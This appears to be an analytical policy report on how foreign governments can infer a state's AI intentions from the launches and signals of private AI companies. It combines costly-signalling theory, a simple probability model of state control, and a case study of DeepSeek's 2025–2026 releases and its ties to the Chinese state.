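# Reading state intentions when private firms build frontier AI

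## Signals, intentions and who builds frontier AI

Governments judge a rival by its intentions (what it wants and plans to do) as well as its capabilities. Intentions are harder than usual to judge with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because private companies build the models and do most of what outsiders can see. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, asked the American AI industry to slow down. Two days later, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Observers in Beijing had to decide whose statements showed what Washington intended. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times then carried an article in which Chinese experts treated the companies' request and the officials' refusal as one policy, aimed at containing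 China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*).

### Why intentions matter

In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1968) defined a state's intentions as the ways it feels it will act across a wide range of future situations. He added that these are seldom detailed plans. On this view, a government can have an intention that no document records, and its own officials may be unsure what they would do.

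A rival's intentions would matter even if its capabilities could be measured exactly, and AI capabilities are hard to measure, so judgements about AI depend more on intent. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, start from the claim that very powerful AI might give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way indefinitely by every instrument of power, though they think it quite unclear whether such an advantage is possible. A foreign government that fears one has to guess whether it can exist, whether the Americans are close to it, and whether Washington would use it to destroy other states. If its conclusions are alarming, Patell and Guest argue, that government may be tempted to attack first, even at some risk of nuclear war. The researchers they cite disagree widely on how likely this is. A less dramatic danger is that frightened governments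 build their own AI more recklessly to keep up.

Inspection would provide limited reassurance. To be confident that a country has no hidden dangerous system, outsiders would have to track large amounts of computing power inside its borders and rule out secret data centres. Even a known system leaves room for doubt, because a model that speeds up scientific research in general can also speed up weapons research.

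### What words can and cannot settle

A government's statements are the simplest guide to its intentions, but most are cheap talk, meaning that the government loses nothing if they are false. A government determined to dominate its rivals has good reason to sound peaceful until it is able to do so.

An observer can learn about a rival's intentions from a pledge of restraint only if restrained and racing governments differ in how willing they are to make it. Suppose the observer thinks the rival is equally likely to race or to hold back, and the rival then pledges restraint. If a racing government would make that pledge as readily as a restrained one, the odds remain even. If the pledge instead requires a sacrifice that every restrained government would accept but only one in five racing governments would, the odds become five to one in favour of restraint.

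Cheap talk can still be informative. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) traces much of the theory to a paper by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, which showed that costless messages can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer. If so, Chinese and American officials should be able to tell each other a fair amount about avoiding an accident that both fear, but very little about which of them intends to lead. Patell and Guest similarly see officials' repeated statements as noisy evidence that a rival should neither ignore nor rely on.

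### Four kinds of costly signal

A costly signal is a statement or act whose costs would deter a sender with other intentions. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to send one. They can tie their hands, for instance by making a public commitment that voters would punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by spending money up front that they can't recover. Fearon's example of sinking costs is mobilising troops, but this is a mixed case because troops in position also improve a state's chances if war comes.

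In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Kai Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, explains that Fearon's two signals differ in when the sender pays and in whether the cost depends on what the sender later does. Combining those two properties gives four kinds of signal. Quek called the two missing from Fearon's pair installment costs, which the sender pays in the future whatever it does, and reducible costs, which the sender pays up front and can offset later by following through. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory, the construction is a sunk cost and the years of upkeep are installment costs. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost because they are expensive to build but reduce a state's losses if it has to fight a war.

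Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The examples below are theirs.

| Signal | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a sender that breaks its word pays | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
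| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, in one payment or many | No | Continued accounting for how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender can offset them over time | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

The AI examples fit their categories less well than the military ones do. A developer that can interpret its own models has better control over them, which it would want whether it meant to race or to hold back. An observer learns little about intentions from an expense that either kind of developer would willingly pay, however large it is.

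In December 2017, Quek tested how large a cost must be to make a threat more believable, using 1,707 American adults recruited online. Participants read that Country X was threatening war with Country Z over territory, and that the cost of the threat to X, either already incurred or still to come, was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to follow through. For sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs, only the high cost raised these ratings compared with no cost. Reducible costs raised them even when low.

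These results apply only loosely to AI. The respondents were told the signal's cost, which a foreign ministry has to estimate. They were also ordinary citizens, although Quek cites a study in which an elite sample reacted much as the public did. The experiment concerned threats, whereas governments mostly want to know whether a promise of restraint on AI is honest, and such promises raise a separate difficulty.

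Suppose a signal has a sunk cost *c*, and that being believed gains a restrained government *R* and an aggressive one *A*. The signal separates the two only if *c* is more than *A* and no more than *R*. Patell and Guest argue that *A* is larger than *R* where AI promises outright dominance, because avoiding an early attack gives the aggressive government the time it needs to dominate everyone else. No value of *c* then works, because the aggressive government would accept any cost that the restrained one would. Tying hands avoids this in principle, as the cost falls only on a government that breaks its word, but the penalty would have to exceed everything the government stood to gain by breaking it. Patell and Guest acknowledge that this is an extreme case. A rival that doubts AI can deliver such dominance needs much less reassurance.

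### When companies send signals too

All of this assumes that the observer knows who the sender is. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner point out that private companies lead much of the innovation in AI, and that a company's interests may differ from those of the country where it has its headquarters. One of the three case studies in their brief covers signals from companies. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a product of similar ability, and the brief treats the lost revenue as an installment cost that made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. That signal was about Anthropic's own intentions, and its natural audience was the rest of the industry. A foreign government could still have looked in it for a message about what the American government wanted, though it contained none.

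Companies have limited control over which of their actions others treat as signals. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that everything a company visibly does is a candidate signal, because others can use it to form beliefs even if the company did not intend to inform anyone. For example, a price cut meant for customers can end up in an intelligence assessment. So it makes sense to use "signal" for any statement or act from which others infer an intention.

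Signals sent at the same time can reinforce or contradict each other, which CSET calls multivalent signalling. When officials and company leaders give compatible messages, each message makes the other easier to believe. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* describes pairing public and private messages as a potentially powerful source of costly signals. Contradictory messages are harder to interpret, and officials who lack the context to judge the technology may misread them.

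A mismatch between a government and a company can mean either that the government is insincere, and the company's conduct reveals this, or that the two disagree. Fearon's distinction doesn't help an observer choose between these explanations, because it concerns leaders who commit their own state and bear the consequences themselves. The observer has to rely on a view of how the other country works, and Jervis's work matters most here.

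### Jervis on perceived centralisation

Jervis's ninth hypothesis about how decision-makers misread other states is that they see the behaviour of others as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is." They fit too many events into one pattern and underrate how much of the other side's policy comes from internal bargaining, misunderstanding, or subordinates who ignore instructions. This is partly because officials see the muddle inside their own government but only the finished policies of a foreign one. They then construct a rational explanation for those policies, even though they know that such an explanation could not account for their own. Jervis noted the same habit among Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives, who each tended to think the other party was more united.

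Governments can damage relations by mistaking the actions of a rival's agents for government policy. In the late 1880s, Washington and Berlin were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government assumed that its own agents were following orders and that the other's were carrying out official policy, so both grew more suspicious. Those agents at least worked for their governments, whereas a company that launches an AI model usually does not. A rival state therefore has even less reason to treat the launch as policy.

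In this report, "attribution" means treating a company's act as the act or the wish of its government. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers discussed AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The writers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power. On the American side, *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, says that the Chinese Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector."

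Neither reading has to be wrong. Jervis illustrated the hypotheses with historical examples but did not count how often observers err, and some coordination may exist even if people overestimate it. Jervis also hypothesized that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are, but allowed that this can be a reasonable precaution if trusting an enemy would do more harm than needless tension with a state that had no hostile intent.

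A reading of a state's intentions can be correct without being sound. Jervis remarked that Winston Churchill, who was right about Hitler, fitted ambiguous evidence to his existing beliefs just as Neville Chamberlain did. People rely on such beliefs most when the evidence is ambiguous, and a company's product launch is very ambiguous evidence of what a government wants.

### Who builds frontier AI

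In the United States, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI build frontier AI. In 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave all four awards with a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon and Anthropic have since been in a legal dispute. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a turn towards "ad hoc government control": an executive order of 2 June asked companies to submit models voluntarily for safety testing 30 days before general release, a directive three days later told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, and OpenAI reportedly limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

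Companies build frontier AI in China too. *Red Lines* counts at least seven with formidable systems. DeepSeek is one of the best known abroad, and Qi quotes a JPMorgan analysis that put the summer 2026 models of Moonshot AI and Z.ai close to the American frontier. The Chinese state is more involved with these companies than Washington is with American ones. According to the Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research organisation, the state builds computing centres, funds research programmes and sets standards for evaluating models, and it expects firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into working systems at scale.

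Much of the thinking about signals developed around nuclear weapons, which were under state control, unlike frontier AI built by private firms. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress for larger forces and started a civil defence programme. In the Cuban missile crisis a year later, he announced a naval blockade and evacuated military families from the base at Guantanamo, and Soviet intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Quek counts the evacuation and the hospital order as reducible costs, and notes that the hospital report reached Khrushchev just before he wrote to propose a settlement. The American state owned the warheads, ships and bases and paid to move them, so Soviet leaders did not have to consider whether the blockade was a commercial decision. State control was never perfect, though. In 2007 the Air Force lost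 track of six nuclear warheads for 36 hours.

Comparable acts in AI include delaying a model or giving its weights away. In both countries, a company usually takes these steps and bears the losses. A rival can infer from those losses how much the company was willing to give up, but can learn about the government only to the extent that the government influenced the decision.

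## What a company's act reveals about its government

How much a foreign observer can learn about a government from a company's launch of an AI model depends on how often the government decides what the company does and on what the company would do on its own. A small probability model shows how these factors combine. Its numbers are illustrative and do not measure any real country.

### How far a launch should move an observer

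Suppose a government is either competitive, meaning that it wants its country to win a race in AI, or restrained, and the observer thinks the two are equally likely. With probability *k*, the government decides what the company does. A competitive government then has the company launch, and a restrained one stops it. Otherwise the company decides for itself and launches with probability *b*. This gives:

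- P(launch | competitive) = k + (1 − k)b
- P(launch | restrained) = (1 − k)b

Companies usually want to sell what they have built, so let *b* be 0.8. If *k* is only 0.1, the company launches 82% of the time under a competitive government and 72% of the time under a restrained one. The launch is almost as likely either way, so the observer's belief that the government is competitive should rise only from 50% to 53% (0.82 divided by the sum of 0.82 and 0.72). If *k* is 0.7, the two figures are 94% and 24%, and the belief should rise to 80%.

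| State control (k) | Belief that the government is competitive, after a launch | Belief that it is restrained, after the company forgoes a launch | Chance that a restrained government's company launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 61% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 65% | 81% | 48% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 93% | 24% |

An observer who overestimates government control will read too much into every launch. Suppose *k* is really 0.1 but the observer believes it is 0.7. One launch raises the observer's belief to 80% when it should be 53%. Three launches, if each is a separate decision, raise it to 98% when it should be 60%. A restrained government is quite likely to be misjudged this way, since its company launches 72% of the time anyway. If Jervis is right that observers see too much central control in other states, errors about *k* will usually be in this direction.

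The mistake does harm if it changes what the observer does. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) analyses the security dilemma, in which two states would both prefer peace but each may turn hawkish because it fears the other. In the simplest version of the model, a normal state scores 1 if both sides act dovishly and 0 if both act hawkishly. It loses *l* if it alone is dovish and gains *g* (less than 1) if it alone is hawkish. If *l* is 0.25 and *g* is 0.5, the dovish choice is better as long as the chance of a hawkish opponent is below two-thirds. Assuming that competitive governments act hawkishly and restrained ones dovishly, an observer who sees a 53% chance that the other government is competitive would stay dovish, and one who sees an 80% chance would not.

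Acemoglu and Wolitzky also show that when two states deal with each other repeatedly, one may alarm the other without knowing it. The first state then sees the other's response as unprovoked, and a single misperception can start a long period of conflict.

An observer learns more when a company forgoes a launch than when it launches. With *k* at 0.1, forgoing a launch raises the observer's estimate that the government is restrained from 50% to 61%, while a launch shifts it by only three points. Most companies would have launched if the choice were theirs, so an act against commercial interest is better evidence of government influence than an act in line with it. This holds in the model whenever *b* is above 0.5. A decision not to launch is still weak evidence, because at *k* = 0.1 the company itself makes almost four in five of these decisions.

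The observer also has to know where the company's commercial interest lay, which can be hard to tell. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) recounts that the head of OpenAI called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing". If holding a model back is good publicity, *b* is lower than it looks. At *b* = 0.5, a forgone launch moves belief in a restrained government only to 55%.

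### Permitting, encouraging and directing

The number *k* combines a government's power to order a launch with its power to stop one, but these powers have very different effects on what an observer can infer. With *b* still at 0.8, suppose a government can order a launch 70% of the time but can never forbid one. The company then launches 94% of the time if the government is competitive and 80% if it is restrained, so a launch raises belief in a competitive government only to 54%. If the government can instead forbid a launch 70% of the time but never order one, the figures become 80% and 24%, and a launch raises that belief to 77%.

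So for most launches it is more useful to ask whether the government could have stopped the company than whether it ordered the launch, because an order adds little when the company was going to launch anyway. But the 77% holds only if a restrained government forbids a launch whenever it can. Even a restrained government has good reasons to avoid blocking a popular product, and if it blocks only half the launches it could, the belief rises to just 61%.

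A launch is weaker evidence of a government's intentions when the government encourages companies than when it directs them. A government can subsidise companies, praise them or help them get computing power, all of which raise *b* but leave the decision to the company. If a competitive government raises *b* from 0.8 to 0.9 and a restrained one leaves it alone, a launch moves the observer's belief to 53%, no higher than when the government decides one launch in ten. The subsidy itself is better evidence than the launch, because the government chose it and paid for it.

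Permission is the hardest of the three to interpret, because a government may stay silent either because it consents or because it could not have stopped the launch. Even where the government had the power, an observer learns most from its permission if both allowing the act and stopping it would have hurt the government. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, applies this reasoning to anti-American protests. Such protests can threaten an authoritarian government's stability, but repressing them also hurts the government, so Beijing's choice to allow or stifle them helps observers judge its resolve. Most AI launches pose no comparable danger to the government that allows them, so its silence is much weaker evidence.

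International law makes similar distinctions when it decides whether a state is responsible for private conduct. Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility covers people who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. According to a Chatham House (2026) study of Russia's use of hackers as proxies, the International Court of Justice requires "effective control", so a state is not responsible merely because it funds a group or suggests targets, let alone because it tolerates or gently encourages the group's activities. A state can also become responsible after the event by adopting the conduct as its own, but mere endorsement does not count. In 2017 President Putin acknowledged that patriotic hackers might have interfered in American elections, and Chatham House thinks this alone would probably not amount to adoption.

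The legal test is too strict for judging intentions. A government may badly want a launch, and help bring it about, without coming near effective control. Healey (2012), in *Beyond Attribution*, proposes a looser approach to cyberattacks, using a spectrum of state responsibility that covers attacks governments ignore, encourage, support or conduct. Healey argues that "who is to blame?" can matter more to policymakers than "who did it?", and would hold nations responsible for major attacks from their territory. This may be a sensible way to decide which governments to pressure, but it is too loose for judging intentions, because a government can deserve blame for an attack it never wanted.

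### The dilemma of low control

If a government has little control over its companies' decisions, their behaviour is poor evidence of what it wants. For the same reason, its promises, even sincere ones, are a poor guide for rivals to what its companies will do. In the model, the gap between the chance of a launch under a competitive government and under a restrained one is *k*. If an observer becomes certain that the government is restrained, their estimate of the chance of a launch falls only from 77% to 72% when *k* is 0.1, but from 59% to 24% when *k* is 0.7.

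A reputation for strong control also has a drawback, which Kydd and Walter identified in *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002). In their model, extremists use violence to derail peace talks between more moderate groups. They are most likely to succeed when the other side thinks the moderates on the extremists' side are strong enough to stop the attacks. Kydd and Walter discuss this finding in relation to the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

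An AI launch is far less provocative than a terrorist attack, but rivals can draw a similar inference about the government from it. A government would lose more trust over a provocative launch if its rivals believed it could have prevented the launch. It could defend itself by saying the launch was beyond its control, but rivals would then have less reason to believe its next promise that its companies will keep to an agreement.

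In *Weak sovereignty and interstate war*, Wolford and Rider examine why such a promise can be hard to keep. A government in their model may not want to cheat on an agreement, but it has to spend resources to make its own subjects comply. The foreign state can offer terms generous enough for the government to enforce them, tolerate minor violations, or go to war. In 1916 the Mexican government could not stop Pancho Villa's forces from raiding across the border, and the United States sent in troops. When the Soviet Union was preparing to withdraw from East Germany, Western governments worried that its soldiers might not obey. West Germany let the soldiers exchange their savings on good terms and committed 12 billion Deutschmarks to new housing for them in the Soviet Union.

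A government can police AI companies more easily than armed rebels or a distant army. But if it agrees to slow AI development, it would still have to impose losses on companies that have reasons to resist. The German case suggests that a rival may sometimes need to make an agreement bearable for the companies as well as for their government.

### Models with more than one domestic actor

The idea that a state contains several independent sources of signals is well established in research on war and elections. Schultz's *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (1998) models a state in which the government and an opposition party both declare openly whether they support using force, and a rival state takes both statements into account. Schultz's *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* (2001) finds that war is less likely when both parties can send informative signals than when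 only the government can.

There are two reasons for this result. An opposition party has an incentive to speak out against an unpopular war, which makes it harder for the government to bluff. When the opposition supports a threat, the threat becomes more credible, provided the government did not coerce the support. Schultz tests the argument on roughly 1,800 crises between 1816 and 1984, and estimates that becoming a democracy makes a state a third to a half less likely to start a crisis. Ramsay, in *Politics at the Water's Edge*, also uses a model to show that domestic opposition can reveal private information about a government to its rival.

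A company that openly contradicts its government might inform a foreign rival in the same way an opposition party does, and its support for the government would be more convincing if the company were free to withhold it. But the comparison is loose, because an opposition party comments on a threat that the government makes, while an AI company usually takes the important action itself. The party's main motive is also well known to be winning office, whereas a company might back its government because it agrees with the policy, wants a contract, or hopes for rules that will hurt a competitor.

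Work on cyberattacks deals with uncertainty about who attacked. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who sees a noisy signal of which attacker was responsible and wants to retaliate only against the guilty one. With an AI launch, everyone knows which company acted, but it is unclear how far the decision was its own.

Recent signalling models of AI cover only parts of this problem. Ding models one laboratory that can publish verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, and a second that decides whether to speed up its research in response. Publishing such a warning suggests that the first laboratory may be ahead, but laboratories with the most valuable leads are the most likely to stay silent, so a sensible rival discounts a voluntary warning as evidence of progress. Ding's model leaves out governments. Patell and Guest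 include them but treat each state as a single actor. Neither includes a foreign government that has to interpret a company and its government together.

### Where the simple model breaks down

Nobody knows *k*, and it varies by issue. The same government may decide which chips a company can export but have almost no say over when it releases a chatbot. For a single launch, an observer who is unsure of *k* can use an average. If 0.1 and 0.7 seem equally likely, the average is 0.4, which puts belief in a competitive government at 65%. Observable signs of state direction can narrow the range, but an estimate that fits one launch may be wrong for the next.

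In the model, the government's intention is also fixed before the company acts, although companies help to shape what governments want. Shea, Teo and Levy (2014) argue in *Opposition Politics and International Crises* that an opposition can use the political resources it controls to constrain the government's choices, as well as reveal information to a rival. They illustrate this with the Quasi-War of 1798 between the United States and France. An AI company with money and expertise may similarly persuade officials that their country has to race. A foreign observer who took the company's launches as a sign of a competitive government would then be right about the government's intention, even though no official had any part in them.

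A government's intentions can also change after an observer has judged them, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. New officials may replace those who made a promise, and the same officials may want different things once AI gives them more power. Patell and Guest also note that the American government might become more closely intertwined with AI companies. If so, *k* would rise, and the kind of launch that reveals little about Washington today could reveal much more in a few years.

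## DeepSeek's releases, 2025–2026

On 27 January 2025 the American chip designer Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value as investors reacted to R1, a model that DeepSeek, a little-known company in Hangzhou, had released a week earlier. American analysts soon disagreed about whether the Chinese state was behind R1 or a private company had surprised Beijing as well as Silicon Valley. The evidence favours the second view for R1, but the state moved much closer to DeepSeek afterwards, which makes it easy to assume that it was also behind the launch.

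### What DeepSeek released and what it cost

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024, and R1, which it built on V3, on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a long chain of steps before it answers. OpenAI had pioneered this approach a few months earlier with o1. *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (Sheehan and Winter-Levy, 2025) puts R1 roughly level with o1. Anyone could download R1 for free, and *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* (Mok) puts its price at 90% below o1's.

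The $5.576 million figure that alarmed investors came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3. The company had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export controls. The chips ran for a total of 2.788 million hours, or about 57 days each, and the report assumed a rent of $2 an hour for each chip. The table combines Mok's figures with Winter-Levy's list of what the $5.576 million leaves out.

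| Item | Cost | Counted in the $5.576 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Final training of V3 | $5.576 million | Yes |
| Earlier research and trial runs | Not disclosed | No |
| 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips | About $80 million | No |
| Data centres and technical staff | Not disclosed | No |

Estimates of the full cost vary widely. In an interview, *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment* (2025), Jimmy Goodrich, a fellow at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, mentions third-party estimates of about $100 million. Mok cites unnamed experts who told Reuters that the chips behind the earlier stages could have cost more than $1 billion. Mok suspects that DeepSeek chose its accounting to look as economical as possible, but found no substantive evidence that the published figure was false. The efficiency was still real, since Meta had used more than 16,000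 chips for its latest system.

The cost also bears on who funded the model. A company that could match OpenAI for $6 million would have needed no outside help, but if the true cost was $100 million or $1 billion, the state may have provided the money.

Nvidia's shares fell 18% on 27 January and rose about 9% the next day. Investors had assumed that cheaper training would mean fewer chip sales. Sheehan pointed out that it could instead increase sales, because people might use far more AI if it cost less.

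### A hedge fund's money and Nvidia's chips

DeepSeek began in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to make trading decisions. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, had co-founded High-Flyer with friends from Zhejiang University. *DeepSeek's Background Raises Multiple Concerns*, published in the Jamestown Foundation's China Brief, cites a 2020 interview in which High-Flyer's chief executive claimed that the fund had already put 100 million yuan ($13.8 million) into hardware and was hiring AI specialists on a large scale.

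According to Goodrich, DeepSeek bought 10,000 A100s in 2021. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, but DeepSeek could still legally buy H800s for another year. Sheehan and Winter-Levy conclude that DeepSeek acquired most of the chips it used for training while Nvidia was still allowed to sell them to China.

DeepSeek relied on private trading profits and American chips, which one would not expect of a Chinese state project. It also received technical help from Nvidia. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary about records the committee had obtained from Nvidia. According to Nellis (2026), in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, the letter described extensive technical assistance. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to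 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) adds that Nvidia had proposed offering DeepSeek's model as a ready-made product for businesses. Moolenaar complained that the Chinese military later used the models, but the records suggest that Beijing was not directing DeepSeek at the time of Nvidia's help.

DeepSeek has denied using illegally imported chips, but China Brief notes that it did not release its training code, so outsiders could not check. China Brief also suggests that banned chips reach China through Singapore, which Singapore denies. If DeepSeek did use smuggled chips, it was willing to break American law and had more computing power than it admitted. That would not show that Beijing had told it what to build, because a private company short of chips has its own reasons to smuggle them.

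### The inauguration

R1 came out on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. When an interviewer asked whether the timing was a coincidence or a message, Goodrich said it may have been a coincidence. Chinese state media and nationalist users then promoted R1, Goodrich said, as proof that sanctions could not hold China back, and Beijing hoped this story would deter further export controls. China also announced a fusion-reactor record that day, and it had test-flown a new fighter jet a few weeks earlier.

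R1's launch on inauguration day looks less suspicious given the other constraints on its timing. DeepSeek had finished a first version of R1 within a couple of months of o1's release, so a final version in January was on schedule. The Lunar New Year fell on 29 January, and DeepSeek's headquarters emptied for the holiday, which left about 18 working days that month for a launch. If the company chose one of them without considering American politics, it had about a 1 in 18 chance of picking the inauguration. But a launch would have seemed just as pointed on the day the White House announced Stargate, a data-centre project worth up to $500 billion, or the day the outgoing Biden administration published its last big chip rule. With three such days, the chance of an accidental match is about one in six.

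The launch also went badly if it was meant as a message. Western media took nearly a week to pay much attention, and the cost figure that caused the panic had been public since December. When users arrived, DeepSeek had to stop accepting new registrations. The company blamed cyberattacks, but Goodrich thought a shortage of chips was the more likely cause. A government planning a demonstration for the new president would have had good reason to secure enough computing capacity first.

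An official could still have spoken to DeepSeek about R1's release date. But the fusion record and the fighter jet do not make this more likely, because a country the size of China announces technical achievements all the time. Treating them and R1 as parts of one pattern is the habit that Jervis warned about.

### A state-built ecosystem or an outlier?

A more careful argument for state involvement is that the government created the conditions in which DeepSeek could succeed. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) makes this case in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), which attributes R1 to the "vast political and financial ecosystem" that China has built for AI. It offers three main pieces of evidence about the company itself:

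- Beijing's 2021 crackdown on speculative investment forced High-Flyer to change course, and it moved into AI research to fit the government's priorities.
- By December 2023 DeepSeek was a "national high-tech enterprise", a status that brings tax breaks, subsidies and research grants.
- In early 2024 Liang gave "opinions and suggestions" to Premier Li Qiang, which for CNAS marked DeepSeek as a national champion.

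The first point fits poorly with the 2020 interview, which described High-Flyer as already spending heavily on hardware and AI staff a year before the crackdown. The crackdown may have hastened the move, but it did not start it. The second point is real state support and the best evidence of subsidy before R1, but it came two years after DeepSeek's big chip purchase, so it cannot explain how the company got started.

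CNAS's third point depends on when Liang met Li. Goodrich correctly dates the meeting to 20 January 2025, the day R1 was released. A meeting that late shows only that officials had noticed DeepSeek by the time they sent the invitation. They had reason to, since V3 was out and its predecessor had set off a price war among China's largest technology companies in 2024. Had the meeting taken place in early 2024, it would have shown the government courting DeepSeek a year before the company was widely known.

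China Brief's version of the argument relies more on DeepSeek's local surroundings. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, has a heavily subsidised technology corridor, and a city plan from December 2021 called for developing private AI companies. The provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba together set up the nearby Zhejiang Lab, which funds AI work and recruits researchers. China Brief also reports that Liang's university teacher, Xiang Zhiyu, holds patents with military uses, although most of Xiang's work is civilian. Most of these facts would apply equally to any other AI company in Hangzhou, and China Brief identifies no grant or instruction to DeepSeek from the corridor or the lab.

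Officials encouraged DeepSeek but left the decision to launch to the company, so Hangzhou's plan is better evidence of what they wanted than R1 is.

Goodrich takes the opposite view, calling DeepSeek "an outlier" with "no strong connectivity to the government". Mok also thinks it unlikely that the state planned DeepSeek's rise, in contrast with Huawei's semiconductor work, which many people regard as state-backed.

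Liang's public statements are mostly consistent with this. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese technology site 36Kr, he said that Chinese AI would not follow others forever and that the country needed people at the forefront of technology. Officials would have welcomed that national ambition. But Liang's main goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026) that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and public services. If Beijing had been setting DeepSeek's research agenda, it would probably have focused more on those uses.

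DeepSeek emerged after China had relaxed its rules on generative AI. Sheehan describes how Chinese regulation has tightened and loosened with the government's confidence. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, officials thought China had roughly caught up with the United States and felt able to be heavy-handed with technology companies. ChatGPT shook that confidence, and they loosened the rules.

Calling DeepSeek an "outlier" still overstates its independence. Chinese rules require companies to carry out security reviews and obtain approval before they launch a public chatbot, and DeepSeek's avoids politically sensitive subjects. The government therefore had some power to stop the chatbot's release, even if it had no part in designing the model. As with most launches, the government's approval reveals little about its intentions, because it had no obvious reason to block a chatbot that complied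 with its censorship rules.

### OpenAI's description of DeepSeek

In March 2025 OpenAI described DeepSeek in much stronger terms, calling it "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" in response to a White House request for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* reports that OpenAI warned that the Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to compromise critical infrastructure, and that Chinese rules required the company to share user data with the government.

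DeepSeek's high-tech status gives some support to the description "state-subsidized", although nobody has shown that subsidies paid for much of R1. There is much less support for "state-controlled". OpenAI warned about what the party could force DeepSeek to do, which doesn't show that the party has been running the company. The warning is therefore weak evidence of whether Beijing wanted R1 built or released, though it may be a good reason to keep DeepSeek's software out of a power station.

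OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells access to its models and DeepSeek was giving away a comparable one. The Decoder points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, which sent its own submission, discussed the threat that free models posed to their businesses. OpenAI could still be right, but because of this interest, its claim adds little to the evidence behind it.

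Anthropic's submission depended less on who controlled DeepSeek. Anthropic reported that R1 would provide information about biological weapons even to users who said they meant harm, and asked for tighter controls on Nvidia's H20, a chip still on sale to China. Others could test the claim about R1 by questioning the model, but they could not find out who gives DeepSeek its orders that way.

### How the state embraced DeepSeek afterwards

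Official interest in DeepSeek grew quickly after R1 became famous. President Xi Jinping met Liang and other business leaders in February 2025. That month, Goodrich predicted that the party would watch the company closely and might try to control it more. Sheehan expected DeepSeek's success to bring it more resources at first, and perhaps heavier control later as the government regained confidence.

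Press reports in March 2025 said that some DeepSeek staff faced limits on foreign travel and had to hand over their passports. A government that imposes such limits regards the staff's knowledge as a national asset. The limits are a sign of control over people, but they are weak evidence of who chooses the models or the launch dates.

In 2025 a senior US State Department official made more serious allegations, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to obtain restricted chips. The official also said that DeepSeek was mentioned more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese army and its suppliers. Such records are better evidence of military demand for DeepSeek's models than of state control over the company, because an army can download an open model without involving its maker.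 Services provided directly by DeepSeek would show that the company was involved, but the claim of active support rests on an anonymous account.

DeepSeek's ownership is easier to follow. In June 2026, the company held its first funding round open to outside investors, raising about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion). Some had speculated that the Big Fund, the state's semiconductor investment vehicle, would lead the round. Instead, Liang personally put in about 20 billion yuan, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). A source told Jiang that Liang had assured investors the company cared only about making its models more intelligent.

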